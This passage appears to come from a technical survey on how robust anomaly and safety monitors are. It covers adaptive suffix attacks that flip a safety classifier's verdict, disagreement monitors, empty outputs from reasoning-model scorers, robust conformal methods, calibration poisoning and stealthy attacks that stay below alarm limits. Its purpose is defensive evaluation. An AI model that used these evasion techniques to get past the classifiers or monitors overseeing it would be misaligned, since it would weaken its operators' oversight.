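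Some of the extra misses may come from the rewording itself, since there was no comparison group of attacks reworded without regard to the detector. But other tests have also found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed that attackers could bypass all ten image-attack detectors they reviewed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed the same for 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

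### Random and crafted changes side by side

Biswas's rewriting test compares ordinary attacks with adapted ones, so it shows the effect of adaptation but not how either kind of attack compares with a random fault. In the study of safety classifiers, Leong made a direct comparison with random changes.

The main target was DeBERTa, one of those classifiers. Leong took 100 harmful prompts and added 20-token suffixes that an algorithm had optimized against DeBERTa, an attack that requires access to the classifier's weights. The suffixes changed DeBERTa's verdict from unsafe to safe in 47 cases. Standard jailbreak templates did so only 1% of the time, and repeated rewording guided by DeBERTa's scores succeeded on only one of 30 prompts. Rewording may have worked better on Biswas's detectors because a harmful request remains recognizable in new words, while a hijack can read like ordinary text.

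Leong then tested a monitor that compares DeBERTa's score with that of a second classifier, Llama Guard 3. The monitor raises an alarm if the two scores differ by more than they do on 95% of clean inputs. The test used the 49 prompts that DeBERTa rated safe with their optimized suffixes attached. For comparison, Leong gave the same prompts random suffixes of the same length. The monitor flagged 37 of the 49 prompts (76%) with optimized suffixes and six (12%) with random ones.

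The monitor detected optimized suffixes more easily than random ones, because an optimized suffix lowers DeBERTa's score but usually not Llama Guard's, and the monitor flags disagreement between the two. The average difference between the scores was 0.78 with optimized suffixes and 0.21 with random ones. A random suffix that leaves both scores high causes no disagreement, but DeBERTa then still blocks the prompt. The attacker knew about DeBERTa but ignored Llama Guard, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect suffixes optimized against both.

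A suffix crafted for one model can affect another little more than random characters would. Leong had 20 large language models rate how dangerous the same harmful prompts were with the optimized suffixes, with the characters of those suffixes scrambled, and with no suffix. For 15 of the models, ratings of the optimized and scrambled versions did not differ significantly. The other five, all Claude models, rated the scrambled versions as more dangerous. On average the optimized suffixes changed the ratings very little, but in 59 of the 980 combinations of prompt and model, a rating of 0.5 or higher fell below 0.5.

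A shift monitor can miss an attack almost entirely if it tracks the wrong scores. The monitor described earlier detected only 2 of 40 streams when it tracked DeBERTa's own scores, but 14 of 40 when it tracked Llama Guard's scores on the same 22 attack prompts.

### Coverage under tiny changes to an image

Crafted inputs have also reduced coverage in image classifiers that return conformal lists of plausible labels with a 90% coverage target. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked an ordinary conformal method on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Coverage quickly fell to nearly zero under very small changes chosen to do the most damage to each picture. In a follow-up, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) also found a drastic drop under changes too small for a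 person to notice.

Both studies measure a change by its distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all 3,072 colour values in the picture. Colour values are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distances in the main experiments were mostly below 1. A distance of 0.25, spread evenly, would change each value by about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Neither study reports how far ordinary coverage falls under random noise of the same size, but the drop would probably be much smaller than under crafted changes. If a score changes in proportion to the changes in the picture, the most damaging direction moves it about 55 times as far as a typical random direction does. This ratio is roughly the square root of the number of values in the picture, 3,072. Neural networks follow this proportional rule only roughly.

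The follow-up study also suggests, indirectly, that random noise does less damage than a crafted change. As part of a defence, Zargarbashi and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every colour value, a total distance of about 28, which is more than 100 times the 0.25 in the example. In one setting, the lists still contained the right label 92% of the time and averaged only 2.7 of the ten labels. This evidence is indirect because the network had been trained on noisy pictures and the calibration set contained the same noise.

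Stronger attacks can also defeat methods designed to withstand attack. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, a method designed to preserve coverage under attack failed to do so. The method's guarantee covers only changes up to a chosen total distance, so this failure doesn't contradict it. In a picture with 3,072 colour values, 8 steps in each can add up to a distance of 1.7, while the largest distance in the follow-up study's results on CIFAR-10 was 0.75.

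A loss of coverage is also a different failure from a missed anomaly. A classifier's user doesn't know the right label, so nothing alerts them when the list leaves it out. In a monitor that compares an observed value with its interval, the same loss would leave normal observations outside their intervals and cause many false alarms. Someone who wants to go unnoticed has to move an anomaly inside the interval instead. The coverage experiments show how easily a crafted change can move a score, but they don't measure how often an attacker could hide an anomaly.

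### When the monitor returns no score

A monitor can also fail by not producing a score. Some operators rate how dangerous a prompt is using reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. This text counts towards the reply's length limit. If the limit is too low, the model reaches it while still reasoning and returns an empty answer.

Leong tested this by asking OpenAI's o3 to reply with only a number between 0 and 1. With a limit of 46 tokens (95% confidence interval 41 to 51), o3 gave a valid score for half of the harmless prompts. For attack prompts, it needed a limit of 117 tokens (104 to 129) to reach the same rate. To give valid scores 90% of the time, it needed about 59 tokens for harmless prompts and 164 for attack prompts.

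An operator who tested the monitor only on harmless prompts could miss the problem. At a limit of 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve predicts a valid score for more than 99% of harmless prompts, but o3 returned one for only 13% of the attack prompts. At 16 tokens, o3 and two other reasoning models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned no valid scores for 100 prompts each. With 500 tokens, all three separated the attacks from the harmless prompts perfectly, and only one of the 300 replies was invalid.

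The effect on detection depends on how the software handles an empty answer. In an early test, Leong's program recorded empty answers as a score of 1, the most dangerous rating, so some models appeared to flag everything. A program that treated an empty answer as safe would let every unscored attack through. Leong recommends counting an empty answer as a failure of the monitor.

The difference between 46 and 117 tokens does not show that crafting the prompts caused the extra reasoning. The harmless prompts were simple questions, while the attack prompts asked for something harmful, were longer and ended in an optimized suffix. Leong did not test these three factors separately, and the suffixes were optimized to fool DeBERTa, not to make o3 reason for longer. Both curves come from one model, one scoring instruction and 10 to 30 prompts of each kind at each limit. Leong added the higher limits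 only after the original test produced too few valid scores on attack prompts to fit a curve.

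## What makes interval-based monitoring more robust, and at what cost?

Robust conformal prediction is designed to withstand tiny crafted changes to a picture. It calculates the most that any change up to a chosen size could move the nonconformity score, then moves the calibrated limit by the same amount.

A neural network's raw score can jump after a tiny change, which makes this calculation hard. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages their scores. Two similar pictures have largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much. Gendler and colleagues built the first robust conformal method, RSCP, on this idea in 2021. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, set out its steps:

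1. Choose r, the largest change to guard against, and σ, the standard deviation of the noise.
2. Average the scores of each picture's noisy copies. Scores run from 0 to 1.
3. Convert the average with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. On this new scale, a change of size r can raise a score by at most r/σ.
4. Find the conformal limit as usual, then add r/σ to it.

Suppose r is 0.25, σ is 0.5 and the ordinary limit is 0.80. On the new scale the limit is 0.84. Adding r/σ, which is 0.5, gives 1.34, which converts back to 0.91. If the score is one minus the label's probability, a label now needs an average probability of 9% to join the list, instead of 20%. If the right label is within the old limit for the original picture, it is within the new limit for every altered version, so coverage stays at or above its target.

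### From 10,000 noisy copies to one

Nobody can compute the exact average over all possible noise, so RSCP estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. Yan and colleagues showed that RSCP did not account for the sampling error, which invalidated its guarantee in practice. Their correction adds a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of copies and β is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. With β at 0.1%, the margin is 0.12 for 256 copies and 0.019 for 10,000.

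The corrected method was safe, but its lists were useless because they contained every label. Yan and colleagues then reshaped the scores so that fewer lay just above the limit, where a small increase in the limit would let them in. This change and a special training method shortened the lists by a factor of up to 4.36 on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on ImageNet, which implies averages of about 2.3 labels out of 10 and 59 out of 1,000.

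Later methods needed fewer copies:

- CAS, from Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average. This gives tighter bounds, but the lists become much longer with fewer than about 2,000 copies.
- BinCP, from Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, counts the share of copies on which a label passes a cutoff. Suppose calibration requires 60%. With r at 0.25 and σ at 0.5, no allowed change can reduce 60% to less than 40%, so the robust list accepts labels that pass on 40% of copies. One such calculation serves every picture, and about 150 copies are enough on CIFAR-10.
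- RCP1, from Zargarbashi and colleagues, uses one noisy copy and allows for the attack by raising the coverage target. With the same r and σ, calibrating for 96.3% coverage guarantees at least 90% under attack.

RCP1 produced the lists of 2.7 labels mentioned earlier. On ImageNet, its lists were about as long as those BinCP produced with 64 to 128 copies. With a large model, RCP1 processed 5,000 pictures in under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost six hours. RCP1's guarantee holds only on average over the noise, so an attacker who can predict the noise can break it.

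Qian and Xing instead calibrate on pictures that they have attacked themselves. If the calibration attacks are suitably strong, a method with a 90% target can keep coverage between 87% and 93% over a range of test attacks. Stronger calibration attacks move this range upwards without widening it. The theory is an approximation for small changes, and the experiments used a fast, one-step attack, so a more thorough attacker could still push coverage below the range.

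### Why a wider interval flags less

All these methods widen the intervals so that normal observations stay inside them under attack, which prevents false alarms. But real anomalies are then also more likely to fall inside the intervals and go undetected.

Suppose customers can shift the predicted length of the assistant's reply by up to 60 tokens by rewording their requests. Robust conformal prediction would widen the company's margin from 180 tokens to 240. Faulty replies with errors between 180 and 240 tokens would then pass even without an attack, and an attacker could hide an error of up to 300 tokens.

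To catch attacks, the company has to lower the limit instead, from 180 tokens to 120. Any reply whose error would have been above 180 without the attack then still raises an alarm, because the attacker can't bring the error below 120. The lower limit also causes more false alarms. If 4% of normal replies have errors above 120 tokens, the company gets 4,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

### Alarms that an attacker cannot switch off

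A guarantee against evasion needs a lower bound on the anomaly's score, which the same smoothing calculation can provide. If a monitor adds fresh noise to each input and flags a particular anomaly 95% of the time, no allowed change can bring that rate below 87% when r/σ is 0.5.

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes a stricter rule for image classifiers. It flags a picture unless a calculation proves that every picture within distance ε would get the same label. If an alteration within that distance changes a picture's label, the rule always flags the altered picture, because the original is within ε of it and has a different label. The rule also flags normal pictures that lie near a boundary between labels, or for which the calculation is too cautious to produce a proof.

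*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) certifies the anomaly score itself. Its method can be added to an existing anomaly detector for time series, such as 50 consecutive measurements of response time. It makes 1,000 noisy copies of the series and uses their median score. For a change half the size of the noise's standard deviation (r/σ = 0.5), an alarm is certain to survive if at least 69% of all possible noisy copies would score above the limit. Establishing this with 99.9% confidence requires about 740 of the 1,000 copies to score above the limit.

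Ordinary distance is a poor measure of change in a time series, because delaying a spike by one step counts as a large change even though the shape is the same. Liu and colleagues therefore convert the guarantee to dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that first matches each value with one a few steps earlier or later. The certified DTW distance is

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where R measures how much the series varies from one moment to the next, in total, and M is the largest such variation at any one time. If r is 0.5, R is 0.3 and M is 0.1, then e is 0.31. If R is as large as r, nothing is certified, so a series that fluctuates a lot gets no protection.

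Liu and colleagues tried 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and the share of inputs with a certificate ranged from 11% to 99.9%. A credit card fraud detector with an F1 of 0.003 had the highest share. A certificate guarantees only that the decision won't change, so a detector that is consistently wrong can have one for almost every input.

They also attacked one detector on four datasets. The table shows its F1 scores.

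| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, ordinary-distance defence | Attack, DTW defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| SMD | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Water | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| UCR-1 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The DTW defence scored best under attack on all four datasets. However, the attacks had a DTW size of up to 1.0, while the certified distances for this detector averaged between 0.06 and 0.18. The scores therefore show how the defence did against one attack method, and a better attack might lower them. They are also point-adjusted, which overstates how well detectors perform. The guaranteed scores are lower. On SMAP, a NASA dataset, F1 was 0.96 without an attack, but the method guaranteed only about 0.5 against evasion of size 0.2.

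More noise extends the guarantee but makes anomalies harder to detect. When Liu and colleagues doubled the noise on SMD from 1 to 2, the average certified distance rose from 0.12 to 0.46, while F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.32. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports the same limitation for photographs of manufactured products, although with mild noise its method could guarantee an area under the ROC curve of 98.2% against changes of size 0.2 on one set of pictures. According to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), at the usual attack strength of 8 steps out of 255 per colour value, certified detectors of unfamiliar pictures could not match networks trained on attacked examples, which offer no proof of robustness.

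With labelled examples, a conformal method can also limit misses under attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues extended RCP1 to mark the parts of a street scene that might contain a pedestrian or a car, while missing at most 15% of the relevant pixels. To stay within that limit on slightly altered pictures, they calibrated for about 10%. This enlarged the marked area from 19% to 25% of the picture for pedestrians, who filled less than 2% of it, and from 8% to 11% for cars.

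Like Tramèr's theorem, every one of these guarantees assumes a maximum size of change, which suits sensor readings better than customers' requests.

### Protecting the calibration data

A frozen reference stops an attacker from shifting the limit after calibration, but it doesn't help if the original data already contained anomalies. Reweighting doesn't fix that problem either, because it only corrects for a changed mix of normal traffic.

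In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) studied calibration sets that accidentally contain a few anomalies. Suppose eight of the company's 999 calibration replies are anomalous and have the eight largest errors. The limit is the tenth largest error overall, which is now only the second largest among normal replies. The false alarm rate drops from 1% to about 0.2%, and the monitor misses more anomalies. Bashari and colleagues found this pattern on nine datasets. Fewer false alarms than expected can therefore be a sign of contamination, though an operator might take them as good news.

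Deleting the most unusual examples without checking them can cause the opposite problem, too many false alarms. If all 999 replies had been normal and the company deleted the eight with the largest errors, the new limit would be the 17th largest of the original errors, and the false alarm rate would be 1.7%. Bashari and colleagues instead have people check the highest-scoring examples, such as the top 50, and delete only the confirmed anomalies. In the company's case, this would remove the eight bad replies and bring the false alarm rate back to about 0.9%.

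Their theory assumes that nobody planted the anomalies. The check would still help against the attack described earlier, in which ten replies with errors of at least 400 tokens determine the limit, since all ten would be among the 50 that people read. But the attacker could have used harmless questions that get very long answers, and a reviewer would have no reason to delete those. Planted replies can also have small errors. If 500 of the 999 replies were planted with no error, the false alarm rate would double to 2%.

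To account for deliberate tampering, the CAS study by Zargarbashi and colleagues assumes that an attacker has altered at most k calibration examples. It uses the most cautious limit given by any clean dataset that could have led to the observed one. If the attacker can alter examples in any way and k is 5, the company would use the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th. If k is 10, no finite limit is high enough.

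This again protects coverage by widening the interval. To make sure planted examples haven't raised the limit, the company would use the 985th smallest error. At most five errors can have moved up past it, so it can't be higher than the 990th smallest error in the clean data. If nobody had tampered with the data, the false alarm rate would be 1.5%. The company also has to guess k, and it can't use the data to confirm that the guess is high enough.

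### Adding a second detector

A second detector can restore some of the information that an attack removes from the first. In the test described earlier, Leong compared DeBERTa's scores with Llama Guard's and flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly passed. Using Text-Moderation instead of Llama Guard flagged 46. Using both flagged 48, and adding a third classifier to these two flagged no more. Each extra classifier also adds false alarms. If two classifiers each disagree with DeBERTa on 5% of clean inputs, using both gives a false alarm rate between 5% and 10%.

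A general-purpose language model can also flag these prompts. GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model, rated 41 of the 49 as unsafe, along with 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

The results were weaker when the attacker took the second classifier into account. Leong tested this with pairs of classifiers saved at different points in the training of one larger DeBERTa model. In the table, "stopped" means that the monitor flagged the attack or the attack failed to get past the classifiers.

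| Attacker | Second classifier | Attacks stopped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the second classifier | Llama Guard | 37 of 49 (76%) | 62% to 85% |
| Ignores the second classifier | Text-Moderation and Llama Guard | 48 of 49 (98%) | 89% to 99.6% |
| Attacks both classifiers | Another saved version | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26% to 66% |
| Also avoids disagreement, first pair | Another saved version | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48% to 85% |
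| Also avoids disagreement, second pair | Another saved version | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11% to 60% |

The rows use different models and slightly different definitions of success, so the table doesn't show that avoiding disagreement makes an attack weaker. Some prompts also had low scores before the attack. Both classifiers had first rated 13 prompts as unsafe, and the attack on both got six of those past them. The 37 out of 49 result came from using DeBERTa and Llama Guard together, and no test measured how an informed attacker would do against that pair. In a separate test, none of the 50 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa also fooled Llama Guard, but nobody had designed them to.

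Disagreement also can't reveal content that both classifiers classify as harmful, and the monitor flagged only 1 of 50 such inputs. This matters little if the first classifier blocks them anyway, but a disagreement monitor can't replace that classifier's own alarm.

### How much harm fits below the limit

A miss rate gives every missed theft the same weight, whether the loss is a dollar or a million. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed measuring the greatest harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm in systems that control physical processes, such as water treatment. The paper plots this harm against the average time between false alarms. The better of two detectors allows less harm at the same rate of false alarms.

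*Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) treats this as a maximization problem with a constraint:

maximum undetected harm = the largest harm(x) over all attacks x with s(x) ≤ q,

where s is the monitor's score and q its limit. For one measure of harm, the study proves that solving a set of convex problems, a kind that computers handle well, gives the exact answer.

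Suppose the company's assistant can also issue refunds, about 10,000 a day, and a small program predicts each amount from the order. The monitor raises an alarm when a refund exceeds the prediction by more than a set limit. In normal traffic, the prediction errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $15. An attacker controls 200 of the refunds and knows the predictions and the limit.

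| α | False alarms a day | Largest excess without an alarm | Maximum undetected loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | $46 | $9,200 |
| 1% | 100 | $35 | $7,000 |
| 5% | 500 | $25 | $5,000 |

Going from the first row to the last adds 490 false alarms a day and cuts the loss by less than half. A second monitor that adds up each day's errors does better. If the errors are independent, the total on a normal day has a standard deviation of $1,500, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. A limit of $3,500 would then cause a false alarm on about one day in 100. An attacker who took $7,000 a day would set off the alarm on about 99% of days, and one who took $3,500 a day would set it off on half of them.

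The first monitor is "stateless" because it checks each refund on its own, and the second is "stateful" because it also uses data from earlier ones. Urbina and colleagues compare both types and report that properly combining and configuring detectors can reduce the possible harm in several cases, which they tested in simulations and on real equipment.

Attackers don't always have to avoid every alarm. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarms from "hidden" attacks, which raise them no more often than normal operation does. At α = 1%, an attacker with 200 refunds could let two of them set off the alarm without making the daily number of alarms look odd. Those two refunds could be for any amount. Staff would find them by investigating every alarm, but would miss them if they reacted only when alarms became unusually frequent.

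*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) points out that a higher limit reduces false alarms but leaves attackers more room, and suggests changing the limit at random from one period to the next. If the company chose between 0.1% and 5% by coin toss each day, it would average 255 false alarms. An attacker who wanted to be safe every day could then take only $5,000, compared with about $5,900 under a fixed limit that gave the same number of false alarms. The advantage disappears if the attacker can find out each day's limit before acting.

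This measure works best when the harm can be larger or smaller and the monitored quantity limits how large it gets. Urbina and colleagues note that most attacks on information systems either succeed or fail. If an assistant leaks a customer's address, for example, the maximum undetected harm is the whole leak, whatever limit the company puts on reply length.

### Separate miss rates for separate threats

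An operator testing a monitor should measure at least three miss rates, using the same limit for each so that the false alarm rate is also the same. The figures below are invented.

| Type of anomaly | Source of the examples | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Logged failures with known causes | 3 of 100 (3%) | 1% to 9% |
| New faults | Kinds that nobody used to build or tune the monitor | 12 of 40 (30%) | 17% to 47% |
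| Adaptive attacks | Testers who know the monitor and can try again | 14 of 20 (70%) | 46% to 88% |

The pooled miss rate would be 18%, but as explained earlier, a pooled rate depends on the mix of examples.

To test the monitor on new kinds of fault, the operator can leave out one kind of anomaly while building it, test it on that kind, and repeat this for each of the others. Qian and colleagues did this with jailbreak methods. The interval should reflect the number of kinds as well as the number of examples.

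A percentage alone is not enough to explain the result for adaptive attacks, because it depends on what the testers knew, how many attempts they had, whether earlier alarms would have locked them out, and whether the attacks that got through still did harm. Biswas's rewritten prompt injections, for example, evaded the detectors more often but worked less often. Where the amount of harm can be measured, the operator can also report the largest loss the testers caused without triggering an alarm.

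The interval of 46% to 88% accounts for chance in the selection of the 20 cases, but not for the testers' skill. A better attacker could hide more of the same anomalies, so the measured rate is a minimum. Certificates provide a maximum, because an attacker limited to changes of a certain size can't hide an anomaly whose alarm is certified for that size. If testers working within that limit hide 30 of 100 anomalies, and the monitor has certified alarms for 45, the best possible attacker under the same limit could hide between 30 and 55.
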